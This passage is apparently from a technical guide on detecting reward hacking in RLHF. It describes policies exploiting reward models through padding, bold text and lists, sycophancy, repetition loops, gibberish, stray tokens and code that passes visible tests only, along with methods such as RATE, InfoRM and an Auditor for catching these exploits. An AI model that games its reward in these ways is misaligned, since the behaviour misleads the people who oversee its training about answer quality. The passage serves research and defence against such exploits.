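| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 30.6% |

Both versions of DPO used the same number of prompts, but training in rounds produced over six times as many answers with bold text. A policy that occasionally writes bold text gets more reward for it and writes more of it in the next round, which can raise its reward again. A single batch from the starting model contains few such answers to learn from.

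The AlpacaEval win rate more than tripled in the three-round run, while accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, hardly changed. Some of the gain in win rate may be real improvement that a mathematics test does not measure. But the judge was a version of GPT-4, and length control does not correct for a judge's preference for bold text. Without human ratings, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from formatting.

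### What people think of the same edits

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared reward models' choices between edited pairs of answers with people's choices. For each of five features, a language model rewrote answers to make the feature stronger. Three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority's choice counted as the human one. The reward models disagreed with people about lists in about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate for any feature, and favored lists about as often as people did.

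These reward models had a strong format bias by Zhang and colleagues' 50% standard, but people shared it. The questions were single English sentences, and many probably suited a list. A policy that answers such questions with more lists may just be giving people what they want. The reward models' choices differed from people's much more on length than on format, so verbosity was more likely to be an exploit.

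Reward models and people can have similar overall preferences but disagree about individual answers. The reward models favored sycophantic answers roughly as often as people did, yet they disagreed with the majority of people in about 40% of pairs. Developers should therefore compare the two judgments on each pair as well as on average.

The edits also changed more than the feature they were meant to isolate. The paper illustrates verbosity with the sentence "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The verbose version adds new facts and more technical language, recommending jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentioning cortisol. A rater may therefore prefer it for the advice or reject it for the jargon, rather than judging its length.

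### Why a rewrite needs a second rewrite

Code can delete the marks around bold text without changing a word, but making an answer longer or shorter usually requires a person or a language model to rewrite it. Language models often correct spelling, smooth the grammar and tidy the layout even when told to change only the length. If the reward model gives tidier text higher scores, the developer may mistake the effect of the tidying for an effect of length.

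Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, rewrite each answer twice to control for the tidying a language model does when it changes the length. To test length on a short answer, they ask the model to lengthen it, then to shorten the longer version. They compare the rewards of these two rewrites and ignore the original's. The model has tidied both, so the effect of tidying should cancel out.

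In one example, the original was a short answer about first-person shooter games that began without a capital letter. ArmoRM scored it 0.117. The longer rewrite scored 0.155, and the rewrite that made it short again scored 0.147. The longer rewrite scored 0.038 above the original but only 0.007 above the short rewrite, so most of the apparent gain from length came from other changes.

More formally, let w be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of answer y with that length. The naive method subtracts the average reward of short answers from that of long ones:

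$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i,y_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i,y_i)$$

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of long and short answers. RATE instead calculates a difference for every answer:

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)) - R(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1\\[4pt] R(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)) - R(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

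The average of these differences estimates the effect of length on reward. The estimate can differ between originally long and originally short answers, because shortening a long answer may change the reward by a different amount than lengthening a short one. Lengthening an SFT model's answers is closer to the change that training made, and shortening the final policy's answers is closer to what a fix would do.

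Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should have no effect, whether a movie review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. The estimates from the naive method and a single rewrite showed that starting with a vowel lowered the reward, and this false effect grew with the number of typos. The double rewrite's estimate stayed close to zero. In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and made positive reviews longer on average than negative ones. The double rewrite again showed almost no effect of length, even when length and sentiment were strongly correlated.

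Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects for length than RATE did, and they suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. For eight randomly sampled answers printed in the paper, the average effect of length is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with RATE. Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect, but they show how much the second rewrite can change the estimate.

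One of the method's two assumptions is that unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is plausible for typos, which the language model usually corrects either way. It is much less plausible for changes to an answer's information, because a model asked to lengthen an answer may add an example, and one asked to shorten it may delete a warning. These changes do not cancel out, so RATE's estimate for length may still include some reward for content.

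The second assumption is that unwanted changes add the same amount of reward whether the answer is long or short. This could fail if the reward model penalizes padding in careless text but not in polished text. RATE would then measure the effect of length in text polished by GPT-4o, which may differ from its effect in the policy's own answers.

Some features are also hard to edit. When Reber and colleagues asked for a change of sentiment in a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewrites became questions about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They recommend reading samples and adjusting the instructions until the edits make sense. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since two rewrites for each of 25,000 movie reviews cost about $60.

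### Edits and length correlations compared

This is compatible with the strong within-prompt correlations between length and reward that Singhal and colleagues found, because the two methods measure different things. A correlation describes how reward varies with length among the answers a model actually writes, which also differ in other ways. RATE estimates how the reward would change if only the length changed.

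Suppose each additional fact takes 40 words and earns 0.2 points, while padding leaves the reward unchanged. Length and reward could still be very highly correlated. A policy trained on this reward would at first write longer answers because they contained more facts. Once it ran out of useful facts, padding would gain it nothing, though it might start inventing facts if the reward model could not recognize them as false. If length itself earned reward, the policy could keep gaining by adding padding.

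The within-prompt correlation is therefore more useful for predicting whether answers will grow, while editing an answer is more useful for finding out whether padding alone will earn reward. RATE does not directly contradict Singhal and colleagues. The naive method it criticizes compares long and short answers to different prompts, but Singhal and colleagues computed their correlations among answers to the same prompt. The two groups also studied different reward models, and the more recent ones may depend less on length.

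*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) describes length as a confounder, which a reward model can learn in place of the qualities people want. Only editing an answer and scoring it again can show whether the model rewards length itself or the additional content in longer answers.

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution separately. They lengthened steps by duplicating text or by having a language model reword them more verbosely without changing their meaning. The longer steps consistently received higher scores.

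Duplication is a particularly clean edit because it adds no information and corrects no typos. However, the distributions that Zheng and colleagues show come from steps reworded by the language model DeepSeek-V3, and a single rewrite of this kind can also change the style. Process reward models also do a different job from the reward models in most RLHF. The result is still a good reason to test the reward model used in the run rather than assume from RATE alone that length bias has disappeared.

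### Checking a proposed explanation in both directions

All these tests require someone to choose the feature first. RewardExplainer, the method of He and colleagues, instead proposes features by comparing a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. It then checks each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower the reward.

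Before editing, a language model confirms that the feature is present in the higher-scoring answer and weak or absent in the other. It also quotes the relevant words, which the rewriting model uses to keep its edits local. Language model judges rated the quality of the removals above 9 out of 10 on average, compared with about 8 without the check and quotations.

In a test on FsfairX, both edits had the predicted effect for 48% of the explanations from RewardExplainer's best version. The rate was 36% for GPT-4o's explanations and 21% for an earlier method that chose from a fixed list of attributes. A convincing explanation of why one answer scored higher is therefore often wrong, or at least hard to confirm by editing. Passing both checks is only moderate evidence, because edits that raised or lowered the reward at random would pass both about a quarter of the time. The size of the changes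 and their consistency over many answers are stronger evidence.

In one of the paper's examples, an edit probably made a feature's effect on the reward look larger than it was. The prompt was "Why are waves always on land?", and the proposed feature was asking the user which type of wave they meant. Adding this question to the weaker answer raised its reward by 2.47, but the edit also replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. Removing a similar request from the better answer lowered its reward by only 0.31. Part of the 2.47 increase probably came from deleting the irrelevant question.

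He and colleagues also used the method to look for exploits in RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six likely exploits. One was padding, as when the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy" is followed by a sentence that repeats the same point. Another was a more assertive tone, as when "can expect" becomes "should expect".

The reward for padding can vary with its style. In one example with the reward model FsfairX, the better answer used a short list to explain how red and blue paint make purple, and a weaker one made the same points in a chatty paragraph. Adding conversational filler to the better answer lowered its reward by 3.28. A developer who tested only chatty filler might conclude that FsfairX penalizes all padding, even if it would reward formal repetition.

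RewardExplainer's checks use only reward model scores. They can confirm that adding a step-by-step explanation raises the reward, but not that this is an exploit, because people may want the explanation too. He et al. used a language model to help them class features as probable exploits if they seemed unrelated to the quality of the answer. To diagnose reward hacking, people should compare the edited answers.

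### Edits in the invented run

In the invented run, the developer begins with formatting. A script removes bold text and turns lists into ordinary paragraphs, keeping the words as they were. The developer applies it to all 500 answers from each model and scores them again:

| Answers | SFT model | Final policy | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As written | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without bold text and lists | −0.05 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

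Stripping the formatting lowers the mean reward by 0.25 for the final policy and by 0.05 for the SFT model. The difference between their mean rewards shrinks from 0.90 to 0.70, so formatting accounts for 0.20 of the gain. If the developer had edited only the final policy's answers, they would have attributed 0.25 of the gain to formatting.

The script may also have made some answers awkward, and the reward model could be penalizing that. To check, the developer can add bold text and lists to the SFT model's plain answers. If the reward for those answers rises by a similar amount, awkwardness is an unlikely explanation.

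Raters then compare the final policy's formatted and plain answers to 300 prompts. They prefer the formatted version half the time, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 56%. Formatting therefore raised the score without improving the answers on average, so it is an exploit. The comparison shows no sign that formatting contributed to the fall in ratings, although the interval is also consistent with raters slightly disliking it.

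An even split can also arise when raters want lists in recipes but dislike them in personal advice. To check for this, the developer should look at each kind of prompt separately and count the ties. If raters usually call the two versions equal, formatting hardly matters to them. If ties are rare, raters do care about formatting, but they prefer it on some prompts and dislike it on others.

To shorten an answer, an editor deletes repeated points, empty introductions and restatements of the question, but keeps every fact, example and warning. A second person compares the versions to check that nothing useful is missing. The editor only deletes text, so the trimmed answers do not also gain better spelling or smoother wording.

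Suppose trimming shortens the final policy's answers from 330 words to 240 and lowers their mean reward by 0.40, while the SFT model's answers lose 10 words and 0.05 of reward. Padding then accounts for 0.35 (0.40 − 0.05) of the gain in reward. This is less than the 0.60 associated with the shift in length, because some of the extra text was useful and some of the longer answers also had more lists.

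The developer should not add the 0.35 for padding to the 0.20 for formatting, because some of the padding may have earned reward only by appearing in a list. Making both edits to the same answers shows whether the effects overlap. If the gain shrinks by 0.45 instead of 0.55, for example, the two features share 0.10 of the gain.

Raters prefer the trimmed answer in 63% of 300 pairs (confidence interval about 58% to 68%). The reward model scores the padded version higher, so padding exploits the reward model, and it also lowered the human ratings. Formatting raised the reward model's score too, but removing only the formatting would probably leave the human win rate near 42%.

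The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much trimming could help. A 63% preference corresponds to a lead of ln(0.63/0.37), or about 0.53. The final policy's 42% win rate against the SFT model corresponds to a lead of −0.32. Adding the two gives 0.21, which predicts that the trimmed answers would have a win rate of about 55% against the SFT model.

This calculation assumes that raters apply the same standard in both comparisons. The developer can check it by asking them to compare the trimmed answers directly with the SFT model's. If the result is close to 55%, padding explains most of the 18-point fall from the middle checkpoint. The remaining five points or so could come from factual mistakes or from problems that editing single answers cannot reveal, such as the model giving the same answer to many different prompts.

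## Tests for degenerate outputs

Controlled edits compare two versions of the same answer, which suits padding and formatting. Broken text is different because the developer first has to find it, and it may occur in only one answer in a hundred. Most of the tests need a few lines of code and no raters, so they can cover thousands of answers. All of them also flag some sound text, so a developer should measure how much more often a test flags the policy's answers than the SFT model's answers to the same prompts.

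| Breakdown | Test | Sound text that can also trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | Repeated share of word sequences, compression ratio | Song lyrics, tables, code |
| Gibberish | Very low log-probability per token under the starting model | Rare names, old spellings |
| Stray foreign tokens | Language identification by sentence, count of characters by script | Translations, foreign names |
| Endless answers | Share of answers that reach the token limit | Long stories or programs |
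| Copying the prompt | Share of word sequences that also occur in the prompt | Proofreading, quotation |
| One answer for every prompt | Word sequences shared by answers to different prompts | Standard refusals, required templates |

### Loops

The usual test for loops counts sequences of n words, called n-grams:

$$\text{repeated share} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct n-grams}}{\text{number of all n-grams}}$$

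A sentence of ten different words, repeated five times, contains 47 four-word sequences, one starting at each of the 50 words except the last three. Only 10 are distinct because the text repeats every ten words, so the repeated share is 1 − 10/47 = 0.79. Written once, the sentence has seven four-word sequences, all different, and a repeated share of 0.

This measure depends on length. Two copies of the sentence have a share of 1 − 10/17 = 0.41, about half the value for five copies, although both texts consist only of that sentence. Ordinary prose also repeats more as it gets longer, because common phrases recur. In the invented run, the final policy's answers average 330 words and the SFT model's 180, so the full answers would probably show more repetition even if the policy never looped. The developer should compare only the first 150 words of each answer and leave out prompts where either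 answer is shorter. This test would miss a loop that starts at word 200, so the developer should also compare the last 150 words.

Another measure of repetition is the compression ratio, which is a text's original size divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. The program replaces text that has already occurred with a short reference to the earlier passage, so a loop shrinks far more than ordinary prose. The ratio doesn't rely on spaces between words, so it also works for Chinese or for a long line of repeated symbols, but it too rises with length. Neither measure detects a policy that keeps making the same point in new words, so a person has to read the outputs to find that.

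Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trained a German-to-English translation model with reinforcement learning against BLEURT, a learned metric that imitates experts' ratings of translations. They measured repetition as the share of three-word sequences that were repeated. For long source texts, this share averaged 0.12 in the reference translations. The trained model's translations became more repetitive as their BLEURT score rose. Those with a share above 0.4 scored 42.7 on average, and those below 0.2 scored 42.3. BLEURT had learned from very few ratings of highly repetitive translations, since only 58 of the 247,157 in its training data had a share above 0.4.

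The 0.4-point difference shows that BLEURT failed to penalize repetition, but it is too small to show that BLEURT favored it. A missing penalty alone doesn't explain why the policy moved toward loops rather than some other kind of bad text. One possible reason is that language models assign high probability to repeated text.

### Text that is too likely or too unlikely

The starting model assigns a probability to each token of an answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The average log-probability per token is

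$$\bar\ell(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where T is the number of tokens. Many developers plot perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power −ℓ̄, so a high log-probability means a low perplexity. Calculating the average for the SFT model's own answers gives the normal range.

Gibberish falls far below this range because the SFT model assigns its tokens low probability. Loops tend to lie above it because, once a sentence has appeared three times in a row, a language model can predict each further copy almost perfectly. If the developer checks only for low values, a loop will pass as exceptionally fluent text.

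Suppose ordinary answers have an average log-probability of −1.2 per token. An answer with 30 ordinary tokens followed by 270 looping tokens at −0.05 each averages about −0.17, and one that is entirely gibberish might average −6. But an answer with 240 of those looping tokens followed by 60 gibberish tokens averages −1.24, which looks normal. Averaging over 50-token windows reveals both the loop and the gibberish.

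Perplexity has to use the starting model's probabilities, because a policy that has learned to write gibberish gives that gibberish a high probability. Perplexity can reveal problems that reward does not. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes PPO runs in which the policy fell into a few patterns that earned unusually high scores. Reward and training loss did not reveal the problem, but the collapsed policies wrote longer answers with lower perplexity.

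The KL penalty also does little to discourage loops, because a loop's log-probability is close to zero under both the policy and the starting model. This fits the results of Pang and colleagues, who still found excessive repetition with a large KL penalty.

The over-optimized summaries from 2020, by contrast, were very unlikely under the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues limited summaries to 48 tokens, and the policy had reached a KL divergence of 250 from the SFT model. Because a log-probability under the policy can't be above zero, the summaries' log-probability under the SFT model must have averaged about −5.2 per token (−250/48) or lower. A check for unlikely text would have flagged them.

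One token with a log-probability of −12 among 300 ordinary ones lowers the average by only 0.04, so checking the average alone can still miss a single bad token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, checked answers token by token while training a small model on arithmetic puzzles. At each position, they listed the starting model's most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%. If an answer contained any token outside the set for its position, they replaced the answer's reward with a large penalty.

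To detect broken text, a developer can count the tokens that fall outside the set without changing the reward. Up to 5% of the SFT model's own tokens will fall outside it when the model samples at its normal temperature, so a long answer will often contain a few. A much higher share, or several in a row, is suspicious. The check doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. When the same researchers trained without the restriction, their reward model gave 4.2 points to a neatly written solution that reached 23 when the target was 24.

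Improbable text does not always earn a low reward. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can score gibberish above good reference answers.

### Stray tokens

Language identification software usually labels a whole answer "English" even if it contains a Chinese word, so the developer should run it on one sentence at a time. Counting characters by script is more sensitive. It finds a single Chinese character in an English answer but misses a Spanish word, which the token-by-token check may catch.

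Stray tokens and repetition appeared together in a recent experiment on story writing. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained the language model Qwen3-4B with rewards from a frozen copy of itself, which judged the stories by a list of criteria called a rubric. One version of the training used the whole rubric throughout. Their own method compared stories in pairs and added a new criterion every 100 steps. They then measured the repetition of n-grams, where lower scores are better:

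| Model | Repetition score |
|---|---:|
| Base model | 11.51 |
| Trained with the whole rubric | 13.58 |
| Trained with criteria added in stages | 7.52 |

The fixed rubric raised the repetition score by 18%, and the staged rubric lowered it by 35%. If one method produced longer stories, length could explain some of the difference.

Some stories written after training with the fixed rubric also contained non-English tokens. In one, a string of stray characters appeared where the story should have said how long a reporter had covered small-town oddities. Motwani and colleagues link both faults to a steady fall in the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. They don't report how many stories contained such tokens.

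In this experiment the reward climbed almost to its maximum while the win rate against the base model fluctuated without consistent improvement. GPT-5.2 still preferred the fixed-rubric policy's stories to the base model's in 57.5% of comparisons on a fiction benchmark, despite a moderate rise in repetition. The judge that supplied the reward was not trained on human preferences for this task, so the study is evidence about reward hacking in general more than about RLHF.

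A policy can also insert stray tokens that are ordinary words or punctuation in the right language. Pang and colleagues trained a Chinese-to-English translation model with a reward learned from translations in which experts had marked the errors. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free. During training, the share of translations with an ellipsis rose above three quarters, and a standard measure of overlap with reference translations fell from 23.1 to 21.0 or less. In another run, the policy kept inserting the word "conduct", and wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". Language identification would miss this, but comparing word frequencies in the policy's answers and the SFT model's answers would quickly reveal it.

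### Endless, empty and copied answers

An answer that never ends will hit the token limit, so the first thing to measure is how many answers reach it. Singhal and colleagues report that their policy for technical questions tended to write without end after PPO, even though they had doubled the limit in the original code from 128 tokens to 256. A sound answer can also need more than 256 tokens, so the developer can regenerate the truncated answers with a limit four times as high. Long but sound answers will then finish, and most endless ones will hit the new limit too.

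Reward hacking can also produce almost empty answers. Pang and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that were faithful to every article in a group, using a learned faithfulness classifier as the reward. After training, more than 90% of the model's summaries had two tokens or fewer, although the shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven. In *Stop Summation* (2025), policies that learned mathematics from a process reward model ended up answering with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The paper attributes this to the reward model scoring each step without information about whether a solution would follow.

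Very short answers contain too few word sequences for a repetition test. Counting answers of fewer than five words will find them, but "Paris" is a good answer to some questions, so it is essential to compare the count with the SFT model's.

The developer can detect copying by calculating the share of an answer's four-word sequences that also occur in the prompt. This share should be high for a request to correct a paragraph's spelling, but not for a question about boiling eggs. Copied text, like loops, tends to have a high log-probability because it is easy to predict.

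### One answer for every prompt

Some breakdowns show up only when outputs for different prompts are compared. Stiennon and colleagues print eight summaries from their over-optimized policy. The one for a man who wants to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The posts cover subjects as different as a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend, but all eight summaries contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting" and a misspelling of "thoughtwise", and five end with "pls halp".

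Almost nothing repeats within any one of these summaries, so its repeated share would be close to zero. The researchers point out that each summary also keeps the rough gist of its post, so software that compares texts by meaning might rate the summaries as fairly different. Counting shared wording works better. The developer pairs answers to different prompts at random and counts how many of the four-word sequences in one also occur in the other. A list of the sequences that occur under the most prompts then shows what the policy keeps writing.

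In the invented run, the average shared portion is 1% for the SFT model and 2% for the final policy. The most widespread sequences come from the praise that opens 19% of the final policy's answers. Outside that praise, no sequence appears in answers to more than 3% of prompts. The final policy therefore does not give nearly the same answer to every prompt, a possibility that the edits to single answers could not rule out.

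A policy may also give the same answer every time it sees a particular prompt, while still answering different prompts differently. To test for this, the developer samples eight answers per prompt and compares them. With GRPO, identical answers also stop the policy from learning on that prompt, because their rewards do not differ. Verma recommends checking the spread of rewards, the policy's entropy and answer length when the developer suspects this kind of collapse.

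### Rare breakdowns and averages

In the invented run, the repetition test finds loops in 10 of the final policy's 500 answers, with a mean reward of 1.9. They raise the mean reward of all answers only from 0.88 to 0.90. The mean repeated share is equally uninformative. If the loops have a share of 0.80 and all other answers 0.05, the mean over all 500 is 0.065.

The loops can't explain much of the fall in human ratings either. If raters rejected all ten looping outputs, and the middle checkpoint would have won 60% of those comparisons, the loops account for six lost wins out of 500, or about one percentage point of the 18-point fall. This loss also overlaps with the effect of padding, because an editor who trims repeated passages also removes loops.

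Rare loops still matter because an answer that scores a full point above the others on the same prompt is strongly reinforced, so a rare loop can become common within a few updates. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* also found that the rewards for a policy's answers developed a long tail as training went wrong. Plotting only the mean will reveal little of this, so it is better to plot the share of answers above a repetition threshold and the highest rewards in each batch, and to read the answers that earned those rewards. Loops might make up 2% of all answers but 7 of the 20 highest-scoring ones.

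Detecting rare breakdowns also takes many samples. A fault that affects one answer in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 500 answers, and a 99% chance in 5,000. Even the 2% rate in the invented run is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1.1% to 3.6%. Since these tests need no raters, additional answers require only computing time.

### Rewarded breakdowns and unstable training

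Broken text can spread because the reward model scores it highly, or because training has become unstable, for example after an overly large update. The reward curve often helps distinguish these causes. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes PPO runs in which the policy suddenly refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences. Answers became shorter and the reward dropped sharply. If the reward model had favored incomplete sentences, the reward should have risen, so instability is the more likely cause. The researchers went back to a model from three iterations before the failure and reset the critic.

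In the *Stop Summation* runs that ended in "Thank you.", the learned reward increased around step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply, which is the usual pattern of reward hacking.

A falling reward does not always rule out reward hacking, however. Another run in the same study combined the process reward model with an automatic check of the final result on some problems. Up to step 360, incorrect answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, and training continued normally. At step 361, answers that the check accepted as correct also became highly repetitive or reached the token limit. Reward and accuracy both collapsed at step 365. Repetitive answers had earned the full reward for correctness a few updates earlier, but someone who looked only at the collapse would probably have called it instability.

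The researchers conclude that these rewarded repetitions caused the collapse, and the order of events supports this. Their follow-up experiment, in which such answers got no reward for correctness, is harder to interpret because the change hardly helped. They say the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their repetition score could not detect. That is plausible, and it would mean that a score used in training is no longer a reliable test for the same fault. But the result is also consistent with something else having caused the collapse.

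Scoring the broken answers gives more direct evidence than the curves. In the invented run, the developer cuts each of the ten loops after its first pass and scores the shortened answers. Their mean reward falls from 1.9 to 1.1, so the reward model does score the loops higher, perhaps partly because they are long. If the reward had risen, the loops would have spread even though the reward model scored them lower, and the developer should have examined the learning rate, the size of the updates and the critic. If the reward had not changed, that would have suggested that repetition doesn't affect the reward model's scores, just as it barely affected BLEURT's.

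## Signals inside the reward model and the policy

All the tests so far check for features that can be named, such as length, lists or repeated words. Even automated searches find only what a language model can describe or a short piece of code can count. A policy might earn reward by sounding falsely confident in a way nobody has thought to measure. Some researchers therefore study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an answer. A reward model with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically turns each answer into around 4,000 numbers before its last layer combines them into one score. Two answers with the same score can therefore have very different activations.

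An answer can produce unusual activations without being bad, so someone still has to check whether the answers a method flags are worse, and why.

### Distance from the SFT model's answers

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces InfoRM, a reward model whose activations are easier to monitor. InfoRM compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers and calculates the reward from those numbers alone. Training penalizes the amount of information they carry, a method called an information bottleneck, so the model should keep only what helps it predict people's choices.

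For every number in the list, InfoRM computes a mean m and a spread v from the answer, then samples the number from a normal distribution with those values. A small network g converts the sampled list s into the reward. If people preferred answer w to answer l, training maximizes

$$\log \sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big) - \lambda \sum_{y\in\{w,l\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(m_y,v_y^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big)$$

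The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. The second adds up the KL divergence over all the numbers in both lists. It is zero if m is 0 and v is 1 throughout, but the lists are then pure noise. Recording a feature precisely increases the divergence. A number with a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.1 has a KL divergence of about 3.8, which adds a penalty of 0.38 when λ is 0.1, the value that worked best in the experiments. The model benefits from such precision only if the feature improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty.

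Compression did not make the reward model less accurate. With Llama2-7B, accuracy stayed at about 74% on helpfulness comparisons like those in training and rose from 64.9% to 68.7% on RewardBench, a benchmark of other comparisons.

To monitor a policy, the developer runs many SFT answers through InfoRM and calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their lists. The Mahalanobis distance of a new answer is

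$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

This is an answer's distance from the average SFT answer, relative to how much SFT answers vary in that direction. Suppose two numbers in the list are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that differs from the average by one unit has a distance of 1 if it differs only on the first number and 10 if it differs only on the second, while the straight-line distance is 1 in both cases. When Miao and colleagues tried straight-line distance, exploits and normal answers overlapped heavily.

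If the SFT lists follow a normal distribution with k dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. Each answer then has a p-value, the chance that an SFT answer would lie at least as far out. The alarm, which the researchers call the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), is the share of the policy's N answers with a p-value below 0.01:

$$\text{MOP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\,1-F_k(D_i^2)<0.01\,\big]$$

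where F_k is the cumulative chi-squared distribution. With 128 dimensions, a typical SFT answer has a distance of about 11.3, and an answer counts as an outlier beyond about 13.0.

In theory, 1% of SFT answers should count as outliers. The real share can be much higher, because a covariance matrix for 128 dimensions has over 8,000 separate values to estimate. If the developer in the invented run estimated it from only 500 SFT answers, more than half of new SFT answers would count as outliers. With 5,000 answers, the share would be about 2%. The developer should therefore test the alarm on SFT answers not used in the estimate.

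### What the outlier alarm detected

Miao and colleagues tested the alarm on policies based on four language models, with prompts from 15 datasets. When they trained a policy against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first, then rose sharply. The policy's win rate against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4, also fell late in training. In another test, with Llama2-7B, stopping training when the alarm rose gave a higher win rate than finishing the run.

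To check individual answers, the researchers asked GPT-4 to flag exploits, using severe repetition, needless refusal, and straying from the question as criteria. One example answers a question about soil for cacti, wishes the reader luck, and then explains how to move a succulent outdoors. The answers GPT-4 flagged lay much farther from the SFT answers than the others did. The researchers show this separation in plots, which make it hard to judge how often the alarm would be wrong.

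GPT-4 therefore supplied both kinds of evidence that the answers were worse. The researchers cite studies in which its judgments agreed well with people's, but they did not ask people to rate the flagged answers. GPT-4's criteria also leave out formatting, so the experiment doesn't show whether the alarm would detect too many lists or emojis.

The alarm needs preference data and SFT answers but no examples of exploits. It also needs InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's activations did not reliably correspond to exploits. The developer can still train the policy against an ordinary reward model and use InfoRM only for monitoring, as the researchers did in some of their tests.

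A high value shows that answers have changed, but it does not identify an exploit or prove that there is one, because unusually good answers can also lie far from the SFT model's. A feature that the compression discards cannot raise the value. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model, which suggests that the compression removed some of the reward for length. If the compressed representation no longer records length, a padded answer will look normal unless the padding changes something else. But if raters usually chose the longer answer, length predicts their choices, so InfoRM may keep it and reward it.

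### A classifier trained on examples of exploits

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognize exploits from the reward model's activations. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one called the Auditor, which takes the activations just before the reward model's last layer and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. The researchers tested it on sycophancy, excessive length, and code that passes visible tests without solving the problem.

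The genuine examples were preferred answers from the preference data, which the researchers checked with measures specific to each task. To choose the exploits automatically, they compared a suspect answer h with the preferred answer w and the rejected answer l to the same prompt:

$$S = (1-C)\,G, \qquad G=\max\left(0,\ \frac{r_h-r_w}{|r_w-r_l|}\right)$$

G is the suspect answer's score lead over the preferred answer, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C is the cosine similarity between two directions in the activations, one from the rejected answer to the suspect answer and the other from the rejected answer to the preferred answer. If the rejected answer scores 0.6, the preferred answer 1.0 and the suspect answer 1.4, G is 1. If C is 0.2, S is then 0.8. A high S means that the suspect answer outscored the preferred one, but the two differ from the rejected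 answer in different ways.

This way of choosing examples could have taught the Auditor just to measure C. The researchers therefore collected genuine answers with a low C and exploits with a high C, the reverse of the usual pattern. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine answer, so guessing gives 0.5. On these examples, the Auditor's AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, while that of a classifier using the preference direction alone fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

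In another test, the researchers compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits, all with high rewards. GPT-4 judged the answers from their text alone:

| Average score | Genuine answers | Exploits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's scores are close because the researchers selected answers that scored above 0.85. The Auditor separated genuine answers from exploits better than GPT-4 did, but the genuine answers came from the preference data and the exploits came from a model that the researchers had trained. The Auditor may partly have detected that model's style. A stronger test would use genuine and exploitative answers from the same policy.

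The Auditor detected some kinds of exploits it was not trained on better than others. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, its AUC was 0.75 to 0.77, not far below the 0.79 to 0.82 for exploits it was trained on. When either the training or the test involved code, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62. A low score from the Auditor therefore doesn't rule out a new kind of exploit.

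Because the Auditor transfers well between sycophancy and length, its flags do not identify which exploit occurred. An Auditor trained on length may flag an answer because it is flattering rather than long.

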